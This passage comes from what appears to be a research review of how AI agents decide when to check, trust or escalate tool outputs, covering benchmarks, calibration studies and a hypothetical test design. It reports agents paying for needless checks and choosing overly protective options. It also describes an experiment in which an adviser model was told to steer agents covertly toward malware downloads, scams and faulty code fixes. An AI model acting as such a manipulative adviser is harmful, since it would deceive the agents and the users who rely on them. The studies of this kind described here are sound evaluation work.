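| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 5 |
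| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 8 |

Accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, while regret measures how serious each one was. DeepSeek made slightly fewer right decisions than Gemini but had about a third as much regret. Accuracy also counts each failure to give a readable answer as an error, and these failures ended the run. At least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors must have been of this kind, judging by the number of decisions it never reached.

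### Needless tests and missed ones

Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 (91%) of the 32 scenarios where it should have skipped one, and chose the best test in 38 (90%) of the 42 scenarios where testing was worthwhile. It therefore tested almost regardless of whether the test was worth the fee, which can't be seen from the second figure alone. GPT-5.6 Sol made the right choice in all 74 scenarios.

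Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have had no expected value even if they were free. In 17 of the 32 scenarios, neither available test could lower later costs, because no result would change what the model should do next. Sonnet still tested in 15 of these scenarios and Gemini in 12.

The other needless tests had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, a team working with an archive could test a junior source at a cost of 0.30. The result would lower expected later costs by only 0.046, so testing raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models ran the test anyway. Gemini's test came out well and its later decisions were all correct, so its finished run would have looked like a success for careful checking.

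Of the 108 needless tests, 107 were on the partner who would not be replaced. The models may have reasoned that information about this partner would stay useful, without comparing its value with the fee.

Models also missed information they could have gathered without a separate test. In 15 scenarios, the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost than another but showed more clearly how reliable a partner was. In a route-planning scenario, booking routes from two advisers had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, against 1.860 for relying on one. But with both routes booked, the model would learn only whether at least one had worked. Relying on one adviser had the lower expected total cost, 8.681 against 9.282. Sonnet chose the better first action in one of the 15 scenarios and Haiku in none.

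Seven of these scenarios had a second version that offered the information as an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but in the original versions it never chose the action that would have taught it about the partner through ordinary work. Counting an agent's checks would not show this difference.

### Reacting to evidence and choosing the right action

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories. Within each pair, the model's earlier actions were the same, but the evidence about the partner or the underlying rules differed. The best next action differed in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their choice in all 36 pairs, but they chose the best action in both histories in only 35, 31 and 34 pairs, respectively.

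In one pair of cases, the partner had passed or failed a quality check while working under a basic contract. The model should keep the basic contract after a pass and move to a more expensive one that rewards performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract, which is even more protective, after a failure. Both models were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a pass, but they chose too much in both cases.

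The benchmark's main lesson is that an agent's reaction to evidence should be measured separately from whether it chooses the right action. These models would get a perfect score on a test that measured only whether an agent becomes more careful after an error. An agent that passes such a test can distinguish good outputs from bad ones well and still be too reluctant to accept outputs.

Knowing the partner's reliability exactly did not always help. When the researchers gave the models the exact probability of each state the partner might be in, across 24 scenarios, Haiku corrected six decisions but changed five others from right to wrong. GPT-6 Luna corrected four and changed three from right to wrong. Most decisions were already right, so these counts are too small to show whether the information helped overall. They suggest, however, that estimating reliability was not the models' only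 difficulty.

The benchmark's main limit is that the prompts give the costs and describe how the partner behaves. An agent using a search service isn't told the service's error rate, the chance that a second search would expose an error, or how much a wrong answer would harm the user. Sol's score shows that it can choose well when given these numbers, but not that it could estimate them for a real tool. The needless tests are harder to excuse, because the models had enough information to see that the tests were not worth buying.

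### Confidence as an estimate of the fault rate

With a real tool, an agent has to estimate the chance that an output is wrong, and it can start from its own confidence. An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches the agent's accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size.

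Calibration alone does not show which answers to check because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated.

Overconfidence makes an agent skip checks it should make. Suppose an output has a 20% chance of being wrong but the agent estimates 5%. With the check from the first example, the true value of checking is 1.20, but the agent calculates −0.075 and accepts the output unchecked.

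Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that web search and a code interpreter affected overconfidence differently. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without tools, with a prompt to use tools, and after reinforcement learning to use tools. The table gives its average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
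|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it used code, though even with code its confidence in them averaged at least 86.8%. The two tools were used on different kinds of question, so the tools alone may not explain the difference.

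Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the act of searching may itself make the model confident. If this is right, code's advantage would shrink when the interpreter returns a wrong number without an error message. Xuan and colleagues did not test that case, but Yang and colleagues found that the agents they tested adopted more than a third of small errors of this kind.

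The study used no models above 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the contrast holds for larger ones. Larger models are also overconfident, however. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents, after they had finished, how likely they were to have succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but it succeeded on 35% of tasks. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

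### Better confidence and better decisions

Training can reduce overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for being confident when right and penalised them for being confident when wrong, while guaranteeing that any right answer received a higher reward than any wrong one. On a set of factual questions the agents had not trained on, this cut the smallest model's calibration error from 0.610 to 0.192, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%. A reward without that guarantee lowered the error further, to 0.027, but accuracy fell to 21.2%.

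An outside program can also correct an agent's confidence. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into the accuracy observed on earlier questions. This lowered calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. They then gave the agent the corrected figure to help it decide whether a search was worthwhile.

Recalibrating an agent's confidence score does not always improve the decisions based on it. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied when to hand an agent's task to an expert. They replayed tasks in a simulated household to the same point, then tried continuing, handing over and quitting. Recalibration lowered the confidence score's error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged.

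Recalibration changed the predicted risks but not their ranking, so a system free to choose its own cut-off could make only the same decisions as before. More fundamentally, risk alone did not determine the best action. Among situations with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, because the expert could not always rescue the task. In the checking rule, a failure score estimates only the first factor, not whether the check can help. Calibration matters more for an agent that compares its confidence with a threshold calculated from costs, because an error in that confidence then leads directly to wrong decisions.

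### Thresholds for acting or asking a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive such a threshold for an agent that can either act on its own answer or pass the decision to a person. If its answer is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average. Passing the decision on costs a fixed amount of the person's time. The agent should therefore ask if:

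p < 1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold for asking is 75%. The formula assumes that the person is always right, so it is equivalent to the checking rule with a perfect check. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a fallible helper by replacing the 1 in the formula with the helper's chance of being right. If the helper is right 90% of the time and no further steps add to the agent's costs, the threshold falls to 65%.

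DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that models use by giving eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, comment moderation and film recommendations. The prompt usually included a simple prediction and how often such predictions were right. Each model gave its own answer, then chose whether to act on it or ask a person. The researchers defined a model's threshold as the accuracy at which it asked a person half the time.

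| Model | Accuracy at which it asked half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as asking for help, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it were more than twelve times as bad. The values over 100% come from extending a fitted line and mean that the model would usually ask even if it were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not specify how bad an error was compared with asking. But someone who swaps one model for another could unintentionally change how often the system asks for help. Model size does not reliably predict the direction of the change: the larger Qwen model asked more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini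 asked much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The models' estimates of their own accuracy were a separate source of error. The researchers inferred these estimates from how often each model asked for help when the prompt gave no accuracy figure. The estimates averaged between 76% and 97% across models, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high in individual conditions, but these errors cancelled out, so its average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%.

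Some models chose better between acting and asking when told that an error was four times as bad as asking. GPT-5-mini's share of right choices rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved when only told this, from 62.0% to 63.9%, but reached 78.8% when it also reasoned at length.

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on film recommendations, which the training had left out. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, so the model only had to copy it and do the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and still calculated correctly from it, but its overall score fell to about 84%. When an error cost four times as much as asking, which puts the accuracy threshold at 75%, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of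 the time.

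## Telling selective checking from copying the tool's errors

An agent can do a sensible amount of checking and still copy its tool's errors, because it may check the wrong outputs or ignore the results. No single measure distinguishes selective checking from copying the tool's errors, but researchers can come fairly close by using five comparisons together.

### Five tests and their rival explanations

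| Test | Result from selective verification | Result from inherited deference | Rival explanation for the result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the tool's output | The answer mostly stays right when the output turns wrong | The answer changes with the output | Inability: the agent had no means of finding the right answer | Give the agent the underlying evidence without the output |
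| Compare acceptance of right and wrong outputs | The agent accepts right outputs much more often | It accepts both about equally often | The agent ignored the tool and answered from memory | Use items where either the tool or the tool-free baseline is right, but not both |
| Compare check rates on right and wrong outputs | The agent checks wrong outputs more often | It checks both equally often, usually seldom | Obedience: the prompt told the agent what to check | Repeat with a neutral prompt |
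| Compare answers after checks that return different results | The answer follows the check | The answer stays with the tool's output | Luck on a retry: the fault had passed and the agent copied the newest output | Keep the fault in place and offer a check that uses another source |
| Change the tool's reliability | Reliance falls when the tool gets worse and recovers when it improves | Reliance stays the same | General suspicion: after a failure, the agent trusts every tool less | Add a second tool whose reliability does not change |

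An agent can pass one test and still adopt most of its tool's errors. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested often made more calls when outputs were wrong, so they passed a weak form of the third test, but they adopted more than a third of each tool's errors.

A generally suspicious agent can also look vigilant in the third test if researchers look only at wrong outputs. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by making checks costly and comparing each model with a copy that has no memory of earlier rounds. It also measures how much an agent checks separately from whom it checks. If one partner's mistake makes an agent check every partner more, the agent has become more cautious without learning who is unreliable.

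### Outdated results that a sub-agent could recompute

Inability is often the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, since an agent that cannot work out the answer has little choice but to accept what it receives. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) ruled it out by design in *The Delegation Danger Band*, a study of sub-agents that take over part of a task. Some agent frameworks copy the parent agent's whole working text to the sub-agent, including conclusions that the parent has since corrected.

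In one example, the sub-agent must name the category with the highest spending. The entries are $40 and $30 for groceries and $50, $25 and $40 for dining. The parent had noted that groceries were highest before the later dining entries arrived. The sub-agent has all the entries, so it can add them up itself.

The researchers compared three inheritance policies:

- Reset: the sub-agent receives only the entries.
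- Selective: it also receives the parent's current, correct conclusion.
- Full: it receives the entries, the current conclusion and between 1 and 32 copies of the outdated one.

The score under Reset shows whether a model can do the task. Hu and Ramachandran kept only task types on which every model in their main set scored between 40% and 90% under Reset. They dropped a budgeting task because the largest of those models failed all 80 attempts at it, so wrong answers there would not have measured deference. The score under Selective shows whether a model can use a note. Full differs from Selective only in adding the outdated copies, so they cause any drop in score from Selective to Full.

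The main set contained four Qwen3 models, which chose among four answers.

| Parameters | Reset accuracy | Selective accuracy | Full accuracy, 32 copies | Chose the outdated answer, Reset → Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% | 26% → 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% | 27% → 51% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% | 17% → 3% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% | 15% → 2% |

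Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model did significantly worse with the full text than with a fresh start, and the paper's title refers to this "danger band" in the middle. The name makes the smallest model look safer than it was. That model did about 30 points worse with the outdated notes than with Selective, but this loss happened to cancel its gain from the current note.

The harm came from the content of the notes. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model received 32 neutral passages of the same length instead, it scored 33 points above Reset. The number of copies also mattered. With one outdated note, the model still scored 24 points above Reset, and few real handoffs would repeat a mistake 32 times. But when the parent wrote its own notes instead of using the researchers' templates, one outdated copy was enough to cause net harm.

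The larger models seem to pass the first test easily, but only when they have the current note. When they were given only the entries and 32 copies of the outdated conclusion, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 85% to 10%. They had resisted the outdated note by comparing it with the current one. Without the current note, they did not go back to the entries, although they could usually add them up when no note was present.

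This last condition is the closest to ordinary tool use, where an output often comes with nothing that contradicts it. However, the models had little room to recompute because they had to answer in at most 40 tokens (pieces of words) with their reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on did not help the 1.7-billion-parameter model under Full, but the researchers do not report trying it on the larger models with the current note removed.

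### Harmful advice paired with helpful advice

An agent can score well on a test with only wrong tool outputs by ignoring its tools. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Under the Influence* by testing six models with harmful advice, with helpful advice and with no advice.

In each of 24 tasks, the agent had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, pick the best offer among sale listings that included a scam, or choose which of four code changes would repair a vulnerability. The adviser was GPT-5, which had the right answer and instructions either to recommend it or to steer the agent away from it.

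Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Harmful advice lowered this by 40.6 points and helpful advice raised it by 19.9, so the models used the advice but did not tell the two kinds apart very well.

The models could tell harmful advice from helpful advice when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the advised action, before they saw its consequences, on a scale from −1 (entirely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The ratings averaged −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. An inability to tell the two apart therefore cannot explain all of the failures, though the request for a rating may have prompted an evaluation the models would not otherwise have made.

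The researchers tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the prompt warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, is an outside program that prompts the model separately for which action the adviser wants, how good that action is, and what the model would do without the advice. The program then chooses between the adviser's action and the model's own. The success rates below are derived from the reported averages.

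| Arrangement | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| No advice at all | 71% | 71% |

The harness kept about 3 of the 20 points gained from helpful advice, which does not support Robinson and colleagues' claim that it largely keeps that benefit. An agent that ignored the adviser would have done about as well overall.

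The harness's formula suggests why. It follows the adviser over the model's own choice only if its trust in the adviser, λ, exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice, τ. If λ starts at 0.5, then after one favourable rating v it becomes:

λ = 0.5 + v² / 4

With τ at 0.7, the program takes the advice only if the model rated it above 0.89. In two of the three environments the agent makes a single decision, so λ has no time to grow. The harness is cautious mainly because of these settings. A version that started with more trust would keep more of the advice's benefit, but presumably also more of its harm.

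The best arrangement depends on how often advice is harmful. By the averages above, following all advice works better than ignoring all of it if less than about a third is harmful. A persuasive adviser with a hidden aim is also harder to resist than a faulty tool, so the 40-point loss is not a good estimate of the loss from ordinary tool errors.

### Tools that stop working during a session

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested whether agents' reliance on tools follows the tools' reliability. Agents had three groups of tools that did the same job, which in the main experiment was finding a meeting time. Only one group worked at any moment, and the tool descriptions didn't indicate which. The working group changed after turn 15 of a session. After turn 40, Ye continued each session from the same saved state in three ways: the first group started working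 again, a group that had never worked started working, or nothing changed. The sessions with no change show how often an agent fails for reasons unrelated to a change.

The table gives the share of the next 25 turns in which the agent completed the task, over 16 sessions per model.

| Model | No change | Back to the first group | Change to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
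| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

These faults were visible to the agents, since a tool outside the working group returned a bare failure signal, but agents kept using the old tools. In one session, DeepSeek noted that every call had failed, took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead, and repeated this routine with the same failing tools for the rest of the 25 turns. In a small number of sessions with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, Ye changed the failure signal to say that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and the results barely changed.

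An agent can miss a change because it keeps using a tool it trusted, or because it had not found a reliable tool before the change. DeepSeek had settled on the working group before the change in 12 of 16 sessions, making at least 80% of its calls there. When it missed the new group in those sessions, it went back to the old one. MiMo had settled in only two sessions, so its main difficulty was finding a reliable group in the first place.

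GPT-5.5 kept completing tasks by calling more of the tool groups. It called all three on 51% of turns after the change to a new group, compared with 16% when nothing had changed. It responded to the failures more by trying everything than by shifting its reliance to the tools that worked. That is a good way to finish a task when failures are visible. If the bad groups had returned plausible but wrong times, the agent would have had three answers and still needed a way to choose among them.

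Ye also tried a prompt that told agents to keep using whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed. Ye scored the sessions by set-shifting accuracy, the product of the shares of calls that reached the working group after each change. GPT-5.5's mean score was 0.14 without the prompt and 0.86 with it. DeepSeek's went up from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models barely improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek would pass the fifth test with this prompt, but that would show that they can follow a rule they were given, since they mostly did not behave this way without it.

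Poor tracking of past performance may not be the main obstacle to selective checking. On one set of questions in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models could use a record of earlier exchanges to identify the most reliable of several peers more than 90% of the time. Acting on such knowledge is a separate step. Chu and Huang found that models responded to evidence in the right direction but still chose too much protection. In Yang and colleagues' search test, reliability labels changed adoption only slightly.

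### Checks aimed at the wrong records

An agent can check selectively but choose badly what to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories inherited from earlier work, each linked to a source record. The agents could open two records before making a business decision. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be used again. In half the runs, a later record had withdrawn that prohibition, and the agent could learn this only by opening the link.

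An agent choosing at random would open that record a third of the time. The six models in the main run opened it in 20.1% of runs. When Nakayashiki removed the bad result and the prohibition from the same memory, they opened it in 66.9%, so the checks were far from random. An earlier Nakayashiki study found that agents use their checks on memories that support the plan they already hold.

When the prohibition was out of date, 77.3% of decisions still obeyed it. The agents followed the current record in all 32 runs where they opened it themselves, but in only 2 of the other 118. When the experimenter used one of the two slots to supply that record, the number of decisions that followed it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. When the prohibition was still in force, supplying the record changed almost nothing. These agents therefore passed the fourth test in both directions, and their errors came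 from which records they chose to open.

Nakayashiki's design also shows a limit of the third test. The outdated memory and the valid one had the same wording, so no agent could have checked the outdated one more often. Check rates can differ between right and wrong outputs only if the agent can see some difference between them. When it can't, it makes more sense to compare check rates by how serious an error would be. The agents did poorly by that standard, but we can't conclude that their choices were irrational, because the experiment doesn't establish how often such prohibitions go out of date.

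Agents neglected the critical record when checks were scarce. They opened it 5.3% of the time with one check and 88.7% of the time with four, compared with the 66.7% expected from choosing four at random. Adding one sentence to the prompt also changed what they checked. It told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options, which three of the memories did. Among agents with two checks, decisions in line with the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. A similar sentence telling them to prefer the oldest memories had no effect, so the content of the rule mattered, not just having an extra instruction. The rule suited this scenario because the outdated limit applied to the most tempting option. In other scenarios, it could direct checks to limits that are still valid.

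### The tests applied to one agent

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent answers 200 questions about sales tables. A summary tool proposes an answer to each, and the agent can open the raw rows. Every question runs once with a correct summary and once with a wrong one. The wrong summary stays wrong if the agent calls the tool again, and the prompt contains no instructions about checking.

| | Right summary | Wrong summary |
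|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the rows | 60 | 120 |
| Of these, gave the summary's answer | 54 | 12 |
| Agent did not open the rows | 140 | 80 |
| Of these, gave the summary's answer | 136 | 78 |
| Total that gave the summary's answer | 190 | 90 |

With the rows and no summary, the agent answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly.

Changing the summary from right to wrong makes the agent adopt 90 wrong answers. The agent had been able to answer 160 of the 200 questions from the rows, so at most 40 of these errors occurred because it couldn't find the right answer itself. Assuming it could still answer those 160 questions, it could have avoided at least 50 of the errors.

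The agent accepts 95% of correct summaries and 45% of wrong ones. It has never seen these tables before, so it cannot be answering from memory. It opens the rows for 30% of correct summaries and 60% of wrong ones, so it is not equally suspicious of every summary. Because the prompt is neutral, the agent is also not following an instruction to trust or check the summaries.

For the fourth test, the researcher repeats the runs with wrong summaries but alters the rows to match the summaries. The agent again opens the rows in 120 runs, but it now gives the summary's answer in 114 of them instead of 12, so its answer depends on what it finds in the rows. A lucky retry cannot explain the change, because the summary tool keeps returning wrong summaries.

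For the fifth, the agent first sees a list of the tool's past answers alongside the correct ones. The tool was right on 95% of the list in one condition and 60% in the other. The agent then opens the rows for 44% of the next summaries in the first condition and 46% in the second, so the tool's record makes practically no difference to how often the agent opens them.

The agent verifies selectively, but only in part. When it does not open the rows, it accepts 97% of right summaries and 98% of wrong ones, so it copies nearly all the errors it doesn't check. It tells right summaries from wrong ones only by checking, and it checks wrong ones more often. If it had made the same 180 checks at random and used them equally well, it would have adopted about 58% of the errors instead of 45%. The tool's record does not affect how often the agent checks, so something in the wrong summaries themselves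 must be prompting the checks. If the tool began to make errors without that sign, the agent would probably not check more.

### Whether more capable models defer less

The studies disagree, partly because they measure different things. Hu and Ramachandran found that more capable models showed less deference on all four of their task types. With eight outdated notes, 20% of the smallest model's answers on HotpotQA were outdated, compared with 3% of the largest model's. In Ye's test, models with higher scores on a general capability index missed the new tool group less often. That comparison covers four models from four developers, and the models differ in many ways besides capability.

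Other results point the opposite way. Wang and Vemuri's agents agreed with their tool more as model size increased, though this may only mean that the larger models read its output correctly. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) covers 25 models and reports that the answers of more capable models depended more on their own earlier reasoning steps (a correlation of 0.99). The trend held when those steps were correct. Relying on correct steps is usually a strength, so this is weak evidence about wrong tool outputs, but it does count against the idea that stronger models are generally less influenced by the text in their context.

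Robinson and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's success without advice and its success under harmful advice. Across 18 combinations of model and environment, the correlation was 0.28 (p = 0.25). With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the data don't rule out a relation. The effect of harmful advice on a single model could also vary widely by task. It lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success by 75 points in web navigation but only 10 in code.

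Skill at the task and resistance to a wrong claim seem to be separate. Hu and Ramachandran varied the difficulty of a counting task until models of different sizes had the same accuracy under Reset. At about 86% accuracy, outdated notes left the 1.7-billion-parameter model 9 points below its Reset score and the 4-billion-parameter model 14 points above its own. At about 70%, the smaller model was 12 points below and the 8-billion-parameter model 27 points above. So the larger models' advantage did not come only from the task being easier for them. The advantage had limits, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that held up well at counting fell 14 points below its Reset score on a harder addition task.

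Much of the conflict disappears once the results are separated by what evidence the model could see. More capable models seem better at choosing between a wrong claim and a right one when both are in the text. There is much less sign that they look for the right one when they see only the tool's claim. Every Qwen model followed the outdated note when it was the only claim present, and the frontier models that Yang and colleagues tested adopted roughly half of the planted search errors. The Qwen models were small by 2026 standards, and the search test gave agents no clean source to find. A fairer test of current models would give them access to the raw evidence, allow them to recompute the result, and count how often they do.
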